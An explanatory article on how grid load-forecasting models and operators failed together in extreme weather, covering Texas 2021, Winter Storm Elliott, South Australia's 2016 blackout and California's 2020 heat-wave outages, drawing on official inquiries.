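# How forecasting models and human operators fail together under unprecedented conditions: evidence from extreme-weather grid crises

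## How grid operators forecast demand and hold reserves

An electricity grid links power stations to customers over high-voltage lines. Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so power stations have to generate it at the moment people use it. In each area, a balancing authority, or grid operator, keeps supply equal to load, which is the demand on the grid at that moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Some power stations need more than a day to start, so the operator has to decide ahead of time which ones will run. It bases those decisions on forecasts from models fitted to past weather, demand and equipment failures.

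The forecasts are good on most days but least reliable in extreme weather, when errors do the most harm. Between 2016 and 2026, storms, heat and cold pushed several grids in Australia and the United States into emergencies. In some of these, operators made the same error as the model. In others, they noticed the error too late or had no way left to respond. In Texas in February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for four days in freezing weather. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, investigated the crisis together. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), puts the number of deaths at 210 or more, most of them connected to the power cuts.

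### Frequency and load shedding

All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares them to a single large machine whose speed is the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. Frequency falls when load exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds load. According to the same document, frequency has to stay within very tight limits.

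A small shortfall in supply lowers the grid's frequency, which triggers automatic corrections. Electric motors draw slightly less power, and governors, the speed controls on generators, raise output within seconds. A governor can add only its unit's spare capacity, so a 500 MW unit already running at 475 MW can add 25 MW. An automatic control system then raises the output of selected plants. After that, operators start more plants or call for demand response, in which some customers have agreed to reduce their use on request. The added generation and demand response draw on reserves, the capacity held beyond expected load.

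Losing the same amount of generation lowers grid frequency more when reserves are depleted. At 1:18 a.m. on 15 February 2021, a Texas unit producing only 133 MW failed on a grid carrying more than 64,000 MW, and frequency dropped by 0.031 Hz. FERC and NERC attributed the size of the drop to a lack of headroom on the remaining units, whose governors had already responded to earlier losses.

When a grid's frequency falls too low, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which NERC (2019) warned in a petition on frequency standards could lead to widespread blackouts. Each disconnection removes supply and lowers the frequency further. Frequency in Texas fell below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 that morning, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at many power stations. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of further generation would have disconnected, and the whole Texas grid might have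 lost power. Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Operators restored it through load shedding, ordering local utilities to cut off customers in blocks of thousands of megawatts until load fell to what the plants still running could supply.

Operators shed load, cutting power to some customers, to prevent a collapse that would black out everyone and be much harder to reverse. They order the cuts themselves when frequency is falling slowly. When it falls fast, relays disconnect customers automatically, starting in Texas with five percent of load at 59.3 Hz. The two methods need separate circuits. In 2021 the manual cuts grew so large that utilities had to use circuits set aside for the automatic ones, which left less load for the relays to cut, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, a staff presentation of the preliminary findings.

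North American operators use a scale of Energy Emergency Alerts (EEA) to announce how close they are to this point. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of Texas, used the thresholds below in February 2021.

| Level | Fast-responding reserves | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Below 2,300 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Call on contracted emergency reductions in use |
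| EEA 2 | Below 1,750 MW, or frequency stuck below 59.91 Hz | Disconnect large customers who have agreed to it |
| EEA 3 | Below 1,430 MW | Order load shedding |

ERCOT chose its 2,300 MW reserve figure in 1988 to cover the simultaneous loss of one nuclear unit and the next largest unit on the system. NERC's general rule is less strict, requiring a grid to remain stable after losing any single element, such as a generator or a line. Both rules cover only one or two failures at a time, but severe cold can disable dozens of machines in a night.

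### From the season to the second

Grid operators begin forecasting winter demand months ahead. Each autumn they publish a seasonal assessment with two forecasts of peak load: a 50/50 forecast, which has a 50 percent chance of being exceeded, and a 90/10 forecast, which has a 10 percent chance. The methods behind these forecasts are less precise than the labels imply. For the winter of 2020–21, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers all or part of 14 central states, calculated its 90/10 forecast by adding five percent to its 50/50 forecast. The neighbouring Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) based the uncertainty margin in its winter forecast on the highest summer load day of each of the previous 30 years.

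From the plants they expect to have, operators subtract an allowance for planned maintenance and for forced outages, the unplanned losses of generating units. The allowance also comes from the record. MISO's ordinary case used the average outages on the peak days of the past five years, and its bad case used the worst of those five. Five years is a short time in which to meet rare cold. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

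projected reserves = expected capacity − planned and forced outages − forecast peak load

FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) gives the reserve calculations that two neighbouring operators in the southeastern United States made before the storm. Southern Company expected 57,895 MW of capacity and allowed 4,136 MW for outages, leaving 53,759 MW. That would give it reserves of 12,459 MW at its 50/50 peak of 41,300 MW, and 8,297 MW at its 90/10 (one-in-ten) peak of 45,462 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) expected 33,079 MW after outages, which was 2,784 MW more than its 50/50 peak of 30,295 MW but 1,284 MW less than its 90/10 peak of 34,363 MW. TVA could cover that shortfall with 1,626 MW of load management, but it would then have only about 340 MW to spare, even if plant failures stayed within the allowance.

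Operators also publish reserves as a percentage of load. FERC and NERC caution that these margins measure overall capacity and do not necessarily predict how a grid will perform on a given day. SPP entered the winter of 2020–21 with an anticipated margin of 59 percent, yet had to cut power to customers on two days in February.

SPP and ERCOT forecast load for each hour of the next seven days, using weather data from outside vendors. Such forecasts become more accurate as the day approaches. In MISO's southern region, the forecast for the peak of 15 February 2021 was 17.9 percent too low five days ahead, 5.7 percent two days ahead and 1.2 percent the day before.

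An accurate forecast helps only if operators still have time to act on it. Several days out, they can postpone maintenance, call back plants under repair and order slow plants to start. They can also declare conservative operations, which means taking such precautions before any trouble appears. On 11 February, MISO ordered about 5.5 GW of slow-starting plants in its southern region to start, although its forecast for the 15th was still about 4.7 GW too low. Gas plants also needed time to buy fuel. Traders sell gas for the whole weekend on Friday, and this was a holiday weekend, so a gas plant without orders by early Friday the 12th was unlikely to be able to buy fuel for the days up to Tuesday, even if the forecast became accurate on Sunday the 14th.

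The day before the power is needed, the operator decides which plants will run, a step called unit commitment. Staff use software to look for the cheapest set of plants that can meet the forecast load in every hour, given each plant's running cost, its maximum and minimum output, how quickly it can change output, and how long it must stay on once started. They then check whether the transmission lines can carry the power safely. If not, they replace some cheaper plants with more expensive ones.

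On the day itself, operators use real-time dispatch to raise or lower plants' output when other plants break down, clouds arrive, or load differs from the forecast behind that plan. Computers at MISO and SPP simulate the loss of individual lines and plants every two to six minutes and warn operators which losses would overload other equipment. At this stage, the only remedies are the reserves on hand, imports from neighbours, demand response and load shedding.

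### What a load model contains

TVA's model for seasonal peaks is fairly typical and simple. It has 24 regression equations, one for each hour of the day, that estimate how many megawatts load changes with each degree of temperature. The inputs are temperatures in the region's five largest cities, a weighted average of temperatures over the past 72 hours (heat and cold build up over days), the month, the day of the week, and whether the day is a holiday. TVA fits the equations to the previous three years of data. It then runs them on hourly temperatures since 1960 to estimate the load each past cold spell would produce on today's grid, and turns the estimates into a probability distribution.

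The forecast uses six decades of weather data but only three years of evidence about how customers' demand responds to weather. If those three years were mild, its load estimates for past severe freezes are extrapolations.

Forecasts for the next few days use similar inputs, but operators also rely heavily on past days with comparable weather and a comparable place in the calendar, using the load on those days as a starting point. People can intervene in several ways. They can change models, as ERCOT's forecasters did in the week of 7 February 2021, when they switched from a single model for the whole day to several models for different hours. They can leave the forecast unchanged and warn the control room about it, as SPP's uncertainty response team did before the same storm, when it advised that the load forecasts for the coming week might be too low. They can also adjust the forecast manually,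 using their own judgment. The crudest manual adjustment is an adder, a set amount added to whatever the model produces.

### Measuring the error

Forecasters usually grade themselves by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For *n* days with actual loads A and forecasts F,

MAPE = (100 ÷ n) × the sum over all days of |A − F| ÷ A

Take three invented days.

| Day | Actual load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Error |
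|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,400 | 2% too high |
| 2 | 25,000 | 24,500 | 2% too low |
| 3 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 10% too low |

The MAPE is (2 + 2 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 percent. That is only somewhat worse than the three percent many operators aim for, even though the operator was 3,000 MW short on the third day, when load was the highest of the three. MAPE also treats high and low forecasts the same, although a forecast that is too low can end in blackouts and one that is too high mostly wastes money. An operator could have an excellent MAPE for the year and still make a large error on the day when accuracy mattered most.

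Demand is also harder to measure in an emergency. Once operators cut customers off, meters record only the power supplied, so investigators have to estimate what people would have used. For Texas in February 2021, the estimated peak was about 7,000 MW above the highest load ERCOT served that month. Percentage errors for the worst hours therefore compare one estimate with another.

### Three ways to leave the record

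Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and those in which people use it. A single case unlike anything in the fitting data is out-of-distribution. Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022, is a grid example. Most of the operators that FERC and NERC studied had fitted their short-term models to three years of load data. One of them faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its data included no loads at such temperatures.

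An input outside its past range, such as a record low temperature, is the easiest kind of shift to catch, because a forecaster only needs to compare tomorrow's predicted temperature with the coldest one in the data.

A new combination of familiar inputs is harder to spot because each input can pass a check on its own range. Operators knew that load usually falls on holiday weekends and rises in severe cold, but few or none had data on both together. Most wrongly expected the holiday to hold load down.

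The model also leaves out some mechanisms that affect demand. Many homes in the region have heat pumps, which must fall back on electric resistance heating in deep cold. Consumption then climbs steeply, and at −10°F (−23°C) it can reach four times its level at 32°F (0°C). A line fitted to milder winters misses this steeper rise. In this case the missing mechanism coincided with record cold, but omissions can also cause errors in ordinary weather. For example, a large data centre that opened after the fitting period adds load every day, and checking the weather inputs would not reveal the problem.

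In a real storm, errors from the weather forecast and the load model occur together, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed. Operators can partly separate them with a backcast, in which they rerun the demand forecast using the temperatures that actually occurred. They attribute the error this removes to the weather forecast and the rest to the load model.

### The inquiries as evidence

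Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from official inquiries, and those into the American winter storms are impressive. The 2021 report drew on more than 50 specialists from FERC, NERC, NERC's six regional bodies, the Department of Energy and the national weather agency. They issued over 400 data requests and reconstructed the worst two hours in Texas almost minute by minute. Their aim was to prevent a repeat rather than to look for rule violations, which may have made the companies franker.

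FERC acknowledged that many gas producers fall outside its jurisdiction and took part in the inquiry voluntarily. The gas data in the final report came from a sample of companies that accounted for about 22 percent of Texas production.

Some of the evidence is also self-reported. ERCOT's *Preliminary Report on Causes of Generator Outages and Derates* (2021) compiled the causes that generators' representatives gave for their own failures, and plant owners have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Outsiders could not check these causes plant by plant because the companies had answered in confidence, as T&D World reported in *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*. Grid operators also review their own conduct. Even FERC and NERC are connected to what they examine, because NERC writes the reliability standards and FERC approves them.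 They also checked drafts of their 2021 report with the three operators it covered, which surely removed mistakes but also gave the operators a say in how the report described events.

Hindsight is a subtler problem with these inquiries. The 2021 investigators compiled a damning list of recommendations from a 2011 inquiry that could have helped prevent the disaster, but they were choosing from 26 on electricity alone and knew which ones had turned out to matter. FERC's staff likewise judged the decision to shed load correct, which it almost certainly was, but they knew how the night had ended. Inquiries also tend to follow crises, so an equally large forecast error on a day with plenty of spare generating capacity doesn't get a long report.

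The worst gap for studying human judgment is that the published reports contain almost no accounts from the operators themselves. The chronology of the Texas emergency gives frequency to a thousandth of a hertz but does not include what the people on shift expected to happen next. Such material may well exist, since NERC's emergency operations standard, *EOP-011-4* (2026), lists operator logs and voice recordings among the records that transmission operators can use to show they followed their emergency plans. Little of it is published, so researchers usually have to infer what operators believed from what they ordered and when.

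We can still ask of every case what the model assumed, what happened, what the operators could see and when, what they did, and what would have helped. The inquiries answer the factual questions well, except for what the operators could see, which the reader often has to infer from timestamps. Any answer about what would have helped is a judgment about events that never happened, so it deserves less confidence than an inquiry's megawatt figures.

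## South Australia, September 2016: a limit missing from the model

At 4:18 p.m. on 28 September 2016, all of South Australia's roughly 850,000 electricity customers lost power. A storm had damaged three high-voltage lines. The grid could probably have withstood that damage, but it collapsed because nine wind farms cut their output within seven seconds. Eight did so because of a protection setting that the grid operator did not know about and that was missing from its models.

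The operator was the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in eastern and southern Australia. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) reconstructs the collapse using data from high-speed recorders on the network and at the wind farms, so its timings are reliable. AEMO also judged its own decisions from earlier that day, so those findings call for more caution.

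### Ninety seconds

Just before the collapse, load in the state was 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW of it, gas plants 330 MW, and two links to neighbouring Victoria 613 MW. Most of the imports came over the Heywood Interconnector, a pair of circuits that kept South Australia's generators turning in step with the rest of the eastern grid.

Two tornadoes hit transmission lines about 170 km apart at almost the same time. When a damaged line short-circuits, voltage dips across the region until relays disconnect the line, which took about a tenth of a second in this case. Some relays then reconnect the line automatically in case the fault has cleared. Five faults caused six dips because relays reconnected one line while it was still damaged.

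| Time | Faulted line | Voltage at Davenport, in the north (% of normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Northfield–Harrow, in Adelaide | 85 |
| 16:17:33 | Brinkworth–Templers West | 60 |
| 16:17:59 | Davenport–Belalie | 40 |
| 16:18:08 | Davenport–Belalie again | 40 |
| 16:18:13 | Davenport–Mt Lock | 40 |
| 16:18:14 | Davenport–Mt Lock, on reconnection | 40 |

Wind farms began to drop out just after the fourth dip, and more followed after the sixth. Together they cut their output by 456 MW and did not recover. Power from Victoria replaced the lost output, raising the flow over Heywood to about 890 MW.

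The interconnector tripped because voltage fell, not because of a simple overload. As the flow grew, South Australia's generators fell further behind Victoria's in their rotation. Once that gap passes about 90 degrees, trying to move more power across the link only lowers the voltage. Voltages fell across the whole state within a few hundred milliseconds. A relay that measures the ratio of voltage to current then opened both circuits at 16:18:15.8, as it was designed to do.

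South Australia had now lost 966 MW of supply, more than half its load. Frequency, normally 50 Hz, fell at about 6 Hz per second. Automatic load shedding starts at 49 Hz, and generators may disconnect below 47 Hz. At that rate, the load-shedding relays had a third of a second to act, and they needed up to a quarter of a second to measure the drop and open their switches. The remaining generators shut down, and the state lost power at 16:18:16.

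The state had survived similar shocks before. In 1999, 2004 and 2005, it lost between 465 and 520 MW at a single power station and the Heywood link tripped, but automatic load shedding saved the rest of the grid. On those days, far more heavy turbines were spinning in conventional power stations, and their momentum slowed the fall in frequency. They stored at least 7,600 megawatt-seconds of energy each time, compared with 3,000 in 2016. AEMO doubts that a slower fall would have saved the grid in 2016, because the remaining plants might still have been unable to supply the load left after shedding.

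### A counter inside the turbines

When voltage at a wind turbine's terminals falls below a threshold of 80 to 90 percent of normal, its software switches to a mode called fault ride-through, which keeps the turbine connected and helps the voltage recover. One turbine model installed in South Australia can stay connected for 300 milliseconds with voltage at only 5 percent of normal. The turbines could withstand any single dip that occurred on 28 September.

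But the software in many turbines also counted the voltage dips. Each dip strains the tower and drive train and heats the resistors that absorb surplus energy, so the settings limited how many a turbine would ride through in a given period. Beyond that limit, the turbine disconnected, stopped or reduced its output. AEMO learned afterwards that the limits differed widely between wind farms.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Dips that triggered ride-through | Output lost (MW, rounded) |
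|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 198 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 |
| Mt Millar | No cap | 5 | 65 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 26, briefly |

Mt Millar failed differently. Its turbines dropped to zero output during each deep dip, then recovered at only 8 MW per second, too slowly to help. About 35 MW of the total loss came from turbines that shut down because the wind was too strong, a hazard AEMO knew about and had planned for.

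Waterloo, which had a cap of ten, went through the same six dips as Hornsdale and Snowtown and kept running. The owners of the farms that failed told AEMO afterwards that they could raise their caps somewhat without harming the turbines. When AEMO simulated the same storm without the wind farms' lasting cuts in output, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even after AEMO removed a fourth line and another 200 MW of wind power. AEMO could not rule out that something later in the storm would have blacked out the state anyway.

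### Why the model's output looked right

The models that wind-farm owners had submitted to AEMO did not include the counter. If *P* is a turbine's normal output, *n* the number of recent dips and *k* its cap, then after the voltage recovers:

actual output ≈ *P* when *n* ≤ *k*, and about 0 when *n* > *k*

modelled output ≈ *P* for every *n*

The model and the turbine behave identically up to the cap. Engineers could have compared them through years of isolated faults, found good agreement every time, and still learned nothing about how the turbine would respond to a third dip within two minutes.

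AEMO's checks covered how deep and how long a voltage dip could be, but not how many could come in a row. When a new wind farm applied to connect, engineers simulated the faults that would lower its voltage most and last longest. Once it was running, they compared the model with recordings of faults that happened to occur, because deliberately short-circuiting a live grid is dangerous. AEMO knew of no earlier failure from repeated dips in Australia or abroad.

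At 10:35 on the morning of the blackout, the line between Blyth West and Bungama faulted twice, and relays restored it both times. If both voltage dips were deep enough to count, one more such dip would have stopped turbines with a cap of two. Until then, their output would have been normal and the model would have been correct, so there would have been little sign of the problem.

This is an unusually pure case of the omitted mechanism, one of the three kinds of distribution shift described earlier. Operators had no growing error to notice, unlike when actual load diverges from a forecast. AEMO's real-time tools showed a secure grid until the storm damage began. The interconnector opened seven seconds after the first group of wind farms dropped out, and the control-room data refreshed only every four seconds.

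Someone could have found the counter by asking the turbine manufacturers. The caps were settings in commercial machines, and five days after the blackout AEMO was already restricting the affected wind farms because of them. The transmission company, ElectraNet, also had records of as many as 11 faults in 30 minutes. Anyone who had looked at those records had a reason to ask manufacturers what their turbines did on the third or tenth voltage dip, but apparently nobody at AEMO had asked.

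The models were wrong about more than the counter. When AEMO simulated the blackout, it found that some generators initially lost more output after a fault, and took longer to recover it, than modelled. Most of these differences were small, but together they changed the calculated flow over Heywood considerably. With corrected models, engineers found that some import levels that AEMO's limits would have allowed might not have been secure.

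### The decision that morning

Like most operators, AEMO ran the grid so that it could safely lose any single line or generating unit. Australian rules call such a loss a credible contingency. Losing several lines at once is normally non-credible, and operators do not have to prepare for it. AEMO can reclassify it as credible when conditions raise the risk, such as when a bushfire approaches several lines that share a corridor. AEMO then usually restricts flows on the network and changes which plants run, which can raise prices.

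At 8:30 a.m., AEMO staff reviewed forecasts that predicted gusts up to 120 km/h but did not mention tornadoes. They knew that turbines shut down in winds above about 90 km/h, so they monitored wind-farm output more closely and checked that the Heywood interconnector had room to cover the loss. These precautions worked for the type of wind-farm failure that AEMO understood. When wind output fell sharply at about 3:40 p.m. and pushed flow on the interconnector roughly 160 MW above its secure limit, the dispatch system brought the flow back within the limit in under 15 minutes.

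For high winds, AEMO's procedure allowed it to reclassify multiple line losses only if the forecast wind speed exceeded the lines' design speed. AEMO did not keep a record of design speeds and relied on ElectraNet to warn it. When the two spoke at about 9:30, ElectraNet reported cancelled maintenance and crews on standby but no abnormal risk to its lines. That view was reasonable given past experience. Transmission lines in eastern Australia had withstood gusts of 120 to 140 km/h without major incidents, and South Australia had received warnings of damaging winds on 617 days since the start of 2006.

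From 12:57 p.m., the Bureau of Meteorology forecast stronger gusts, of up to 140 km/h. AEMO did not revisit its decision, and later concluded that under its existing practices the new forecast would not have changed that decision. This is plausible, since ElectraNet also said afterwards that it had seen no increased risk. The broad forecast was, if anything, too high, because the strongest gust that weather stations recorded before the blackout was 104 km/h. But the forecasts missed the tornadoes, which brought winds of 190 to 260 km/h in narrow areas.

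Reclassifying would probably not have prevented the blackout. AEMO tested a scenario in which it had prepared for losing all six lines that ElectraNet later identified as vulnerable to high wind, and the blackout still occurred. AEMO had an interest in that finding, but the reasoning is sound. Preparing for the loss of lines does not prepare a grid for the loss of 456 MW of generation, and a model without the counter would not have shown that one could lead to the other. The largest sudden loss of generation that AEMO had allowed for was 260 MW.

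Importing less from Victoria and running more conventional plants would have been a cruder precaution, but it might have done more. It would have left the grid with more room to absorb a large loss of generation, whatever its cause. It would also have cost money on every windy day, and nobody can say how much extra room would have been enough.

### The regulator and the wind-farm owners

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) checked the conduct of AEMO and the power companies before and after the blackout against 50 rules. Its chair, Paula Conboy, described a high level of compliance in "unprecedented circumstances". In *The Black System Event Compliance Report* (2018), the AER found that AEMO had not breached its core duties to run the market and keep the power system secure, but had not complied with five clauses of the rules. The AER also made 13 recommendations.

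AEMO had argued in its own defence, in a report the year before, that without advice of a specific threat it had neither the obligation nor the authority to do more. This may well be a correct reading of the rules, but it also shows a weakness in them. The procedure treated ElectraNet's silence as evidence of safety, when neither ElectraNet nor AEMO knew that tornadoes were coming. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the rules, considered the classification of contingencies in a review that the AER described in 2019.

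The AER separately investigated the 90 seconds of the collapse. Legal action against wind-farm owners followed, and some of the issues went to court. One owner, the energy company AGL, had already argued that its wind farms performed as designed and met both their licences and the generator performance standards. It said all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. AEMO's findings partly supported this argument, since the performance standards contained no specific minimum requirement that would have prevented the cuts in output. But meeting a standard for single faults did not remove the need to tell the operator about the cap.

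### New settings, and what stayed unknown

From 3 October 2016, AEMO treated the loss of several wind farms together as a credible contingency. It restricted the farms' output until their owners raised the limit on how many voltage dips their turbines would ride through in two minutes. Farms with a limit of two raised it to at least six, and some to between 15 and 19. Hornsdale and Snowtown raised theirs from five to 20.

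AEMO also changed how it ran the grid. It limited imports over Heywood so that losing the link alone would not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second, the most that automatic load shedding could handle. It required a minimum number of conventional generators to stay on. It tightened its monitoring of changes in weather warnings and planned a more structured way of reclassifying risks in extreme wind. AEMO proposed stricter licence conditions and performance standards for generators, and began to consider how to manage a fault shared by every turbine of one model, which could take many wind farms offline at once.

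Three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds on 3 March 2017, testing the new settings. The wind farms that had previously allowed only two dips stayed connected, and AEMO thought some or all of their turbines would probably have dropped out under the old caps. This time gas generators failed. The chairman of AEMO's board, Dr Tony Marxsen, said in a statement the state treasurer read to the Parliament of South Australia (2017) that coal and gas plants had also failed to ride through voltage disturbances in 2003 and 2004, and that the common element was "complex software control systems". Raising the caps on wind turbines could therefore fix only part of the problem.

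Some of the caps were still unknown six months after the blackout. AEMO had asked about three more wind farms (Lake Bonney 1, Starfish Hill and Wattle Point). Two of the operators had not replied, and the third said it could not provide the information.

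## California, August 2020: heat beyond the planning standard

California's grid operators had far more warning than South Australia's. On 13 August 2020, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which serves about 80 percent of the state's load, announced that it might run short of reserves between 5 and 9 p.m. the next day. At 6:38 p.m. on the 14th it ordered utilities to start cutting off customers, and it gave the same order on the 15th. CAISO had not ordered cutoffs for a system-wide shortage since 2001.

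CAISO and the state's utilities and energy commissions investigated at the governor's request. Between them, they had forecast the demand, set the planning rule and run the market, so their *Final Root Cause Analysis* (2021) assesses their own work. The *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020) provides a partial check, because the CAISO market-monitoring department that wrote it does its research independently of the rest of the organisation.

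| | Friday 14 August | Saturday 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts CAISO ordered | 1,000 MW, in two blocks | 500 MW |
| How long CAISO needed them | About an hour | 20 minutes |
| Cuts the three largest utilities made | 1,072 MW | 698 MW |
| Their customers affected | 491,600 | 321,000 |
| Longest outages | About 150 minutes | About 90 minutes |

The longest outages were all in Pacific Gas and Electric's service area. The utility had less than ten minutes' notice, too little for its usual procedure for rotating outages, so it sent crews to operate switches by hand. Restoring power took as much manual work.

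### How rare the heat was

By average temperature across CAISO's area, 15 August was the hottest August day since records began in 1985, and 14 August was the third hottest. The agencies estimated that August heat this extreme comes once in 30 years, or once in 20 after allowing for the warming trend. Both figures are rough because the agencies had only 35 years of data.

Demand was much less unusual than the weather. Load peaked at 46,802 MW on the 14th, 4.6 percent above the forecast planners had used for August, and at 44,957 MW on the 15th, 0.5 percent above it. Both peaks were below the level CAISO expected once in ten years.

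### A margin from 2004

Electricity retailers had to contract for enough capacity each month to meet a 50/50 forecast of peak load (called a "1-in-2-year" peak in California) plus a margin, usually 15 percent. Six points of the margin were for the reserves that western grids must hold, and the other nine were for plant breakdowns and above-average demand. Regulators set the margin at 15 percent in 2004 and had not revised it since. For August 2020, the forecast was 44,740 MW and the total requirement was 51,413 MW.

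Heat uses up those nine points by raising demand and lowering the output of gas plants. CAISO's market monitor found that about 12 percent of gas capacity was unavailable during the cuts on the 14th, nearly half of it because of high temperatures. Planners relied on the market to cover anything beyond the margin, but the neighbours who usually sold to California were in the same heat wave.

The agencies calculated how much of the margin CAISO needed when load was highest on each day.

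| Share of the forecast peak (%) | 14 August, 4:56 p.m. | 15 August, 5:37 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Required reserves | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Breakdowns | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Load above forecast | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Demand response already in use | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Planned maintenance without replacement | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Total, before rounding | 17.0 | 13.6 |

On the 14th, CAISO needed two percentage points more than the margin provided, but it served all its customers at 4:56 p.m., partly with power that nobody had contracted for in advance. On the 15th the margin was large enough, but customers lost power on both evenings, after total load had started to fall.

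### As the sun went down

The planning rule was based on the assumption that a grid with enough capacity when demand peaked would have enough at every other hour. That was reasonable when most plants could run around the clock, but solar farms cannot run at night. In a grid with a lot of solar power, demand is often hardest to meet when net load is highest. Net load is load minus wind and solar output, and all the other plants and imports have to supply it.

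On 14 August, net load peaked at 6:51 p.m., almost two hours after total load. Between the two peaks, wind and solar output fell by 5,438 MW while air conditioners kept demand high. Rooftop solar output was falling too, so homes that had been supplying themselves began to draw on the grid.

Planners assumed that solar farms would produce about a fifth of their maximum output at all hours throughout the month. This was too low for the afternoon and too high for the evening. At 6:51 p.m. on August 14, solar farms were producing 1,200 MW less than planners had counted on, and wind farms 640 MW less. The combined shortfall of 1,840 MW was well above the 1,000 MW that CAISO had ordered utilities to cut.

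Planners had also counted on too much demand response. Regulators credited the utilities' emergency programmes with 1,115 MW, but meters recorded a reduction of 762 MW during Friday's cuts. Part of the gap arose because regulators had raised the credit by about 10 percent for avoided line losses and another 15 percent because customers who agree to be cut off need no reserve margin. Another group of programmes, which offered reductions in the market, had a credit of 368 MW but delivered 2 MW during Saturday's cuts. Only 8 MW were dispatched, and the agencies suspected that some programme owners had bid in ways that made dispatch unlikely.

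These problems were known before 2020. Energy commission staff wrote in January 2017 that solar power was moving the peak to a later hour, and from 2019 the market monitor told regulators it was concerned about relying on so many resources available for only limited hours.

### How the day-ahead market hid the shortage

Each day, CAISO runs a market for the next day's power in several steps. On 14 and 15 August, the errors in those steps added up.

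First, retailers enter the load they expect to serve, generators and importers offer supply, and exporters ask to buy power for other states. CAISO's own load forecast is not used at this stage. When supply is short, the market rejects the lowest-priority exports before local load, but it protects only the load retailers have entered, and on both days they entered too little.

Traders can also place convergence bids, which are purely financial. A trader might sell 100 MW in the day-ahead market without owning a power plant, then buy it back at the next day's real-time price. These bids are meant to bring the two prices closer together, and they usually do. But the day-ahead market counts such a sale as supply, and on these two days most of the accepted convergence bids were sales.

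CAISO then runs a reliability check called residual unit commitment. It replaces the retailers' figures with CAISO's own load forecast, removes the financial bids and looks for any shortfall. The hypothetical evening below shows what the check should catch.

| MW | Market | Reliability check |
|---|---|---|
| Local load | 43,500 | 45,000 |
| Exports | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Plants and imports | 46,000 | 46,000 |
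| Financial supply | 500 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2,000 |

In this example, the market accepts all 3,000 MW of exports because supply appears to match demand, but the check shows that the system can support only 1,000 MW of them.

CAISO's software did find such shortfalls, but it then discarded the export cuts it had calculated to address them. The first of its two calculations cut exports, in order of priority, before allowing any gap between supply and demand. The second, designed to produce prices, left the exports in place and relaxed the requirement that supply equal demand. CAISO had once taken its schedules from the first calculation, but after a 2014 market change it took both schedules and prices from the second so that they would be consistent. It also applied the change to the reliability check, where it was unnecessary. When supply was ample, neither calculation had to cut anything,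 so the fault went unnoticed on ordinary days, just as single voltage dips had not revealed the counter in South Australia's turbines.

CAISO had a better load forecast than the one its market used. The last row below is actual load minus the agencies' measure of the retailers' shortfall.

| Peak load (MW) | 14 August | 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 46,802 | 44,957 |
| CAISO's forecast the day before | 46,257 (1.2% too low) | 45,514 (1.2% too high) |
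| Retailers' schedules | About 44,640 (4.6% too low) | About 42,930 (4.5% too low) |

The market monitor puts CAISO's forecast for August 14 about 500 MW lower, but even then CAISO's error would be less than half the retailers'. For the hour starting at 6 p.m., when the cuts began, retailers had scheduled 1,527 MW less than CAISO's forecast for August 14 and 2,866 MW less for August 15. The reliability check used CAISO's more accurate forecast, but the software then cancelled the forecast's effect.

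The companies that schedule load for retailers told CAISO in a survey that they had tried to forecast accurately, but that their best meter data arrived two months late, their models struggled in extreme heat, and they had no earlier pandemic to learn from. *Reply Testimony of Samuel Golding* (Golding, 2021), written for a consumer group, called the big utilities' failure to forecast their own customers' load "imprudent" because they had invested heavily in smart meters. Those utilities accounted for 1,288 MW of the 2,164 MW shortfall at Friday's peak.

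Exports that passed the check received firm priority the next day. According to the market monitor, exports to the Southwest averaged about 2,900 MW across the two evenings. CAISO cut its total exports by only about 90 MW on August 14 and 30 MW on August 15, while its own customers were losing power.

It is unclear whether better software would have prevented the blackouts. CAISO raised imports by 3,000 MW on the 14th and 2,000 MW on the 15th by buying or borrowing power in real time, some of it from the same neighbours that were receiving its exports. If it had refused those exports, the neighbours might have had less to send back. The agencies concluded that the effect was unknown, and the market monitor considered it more important to reform the planning rules.

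### What the operators saw and could still do

Before the 14th, CAISO asked power companies to postpone maintenance and ordered slow-starting plants to run. It also offered to pay uncontracted plants to stay available for a month, but their owners had already committed them elsewhere.

At 2:57 p.m. on Friday, a gas unit at Blythe broke down while producing 475 MW. Operators used reserves to replace its output, then struggled to rebuild those reserves for the evening. They asked neighbours for emergency power and for more room on the lines from Oregon, which added 189 MW of import capacity. They also began to count some ordinary customers' demand as reserves, about 500 MW at first and later 1,000 MW, because utilities could cut it off within ten minutes.

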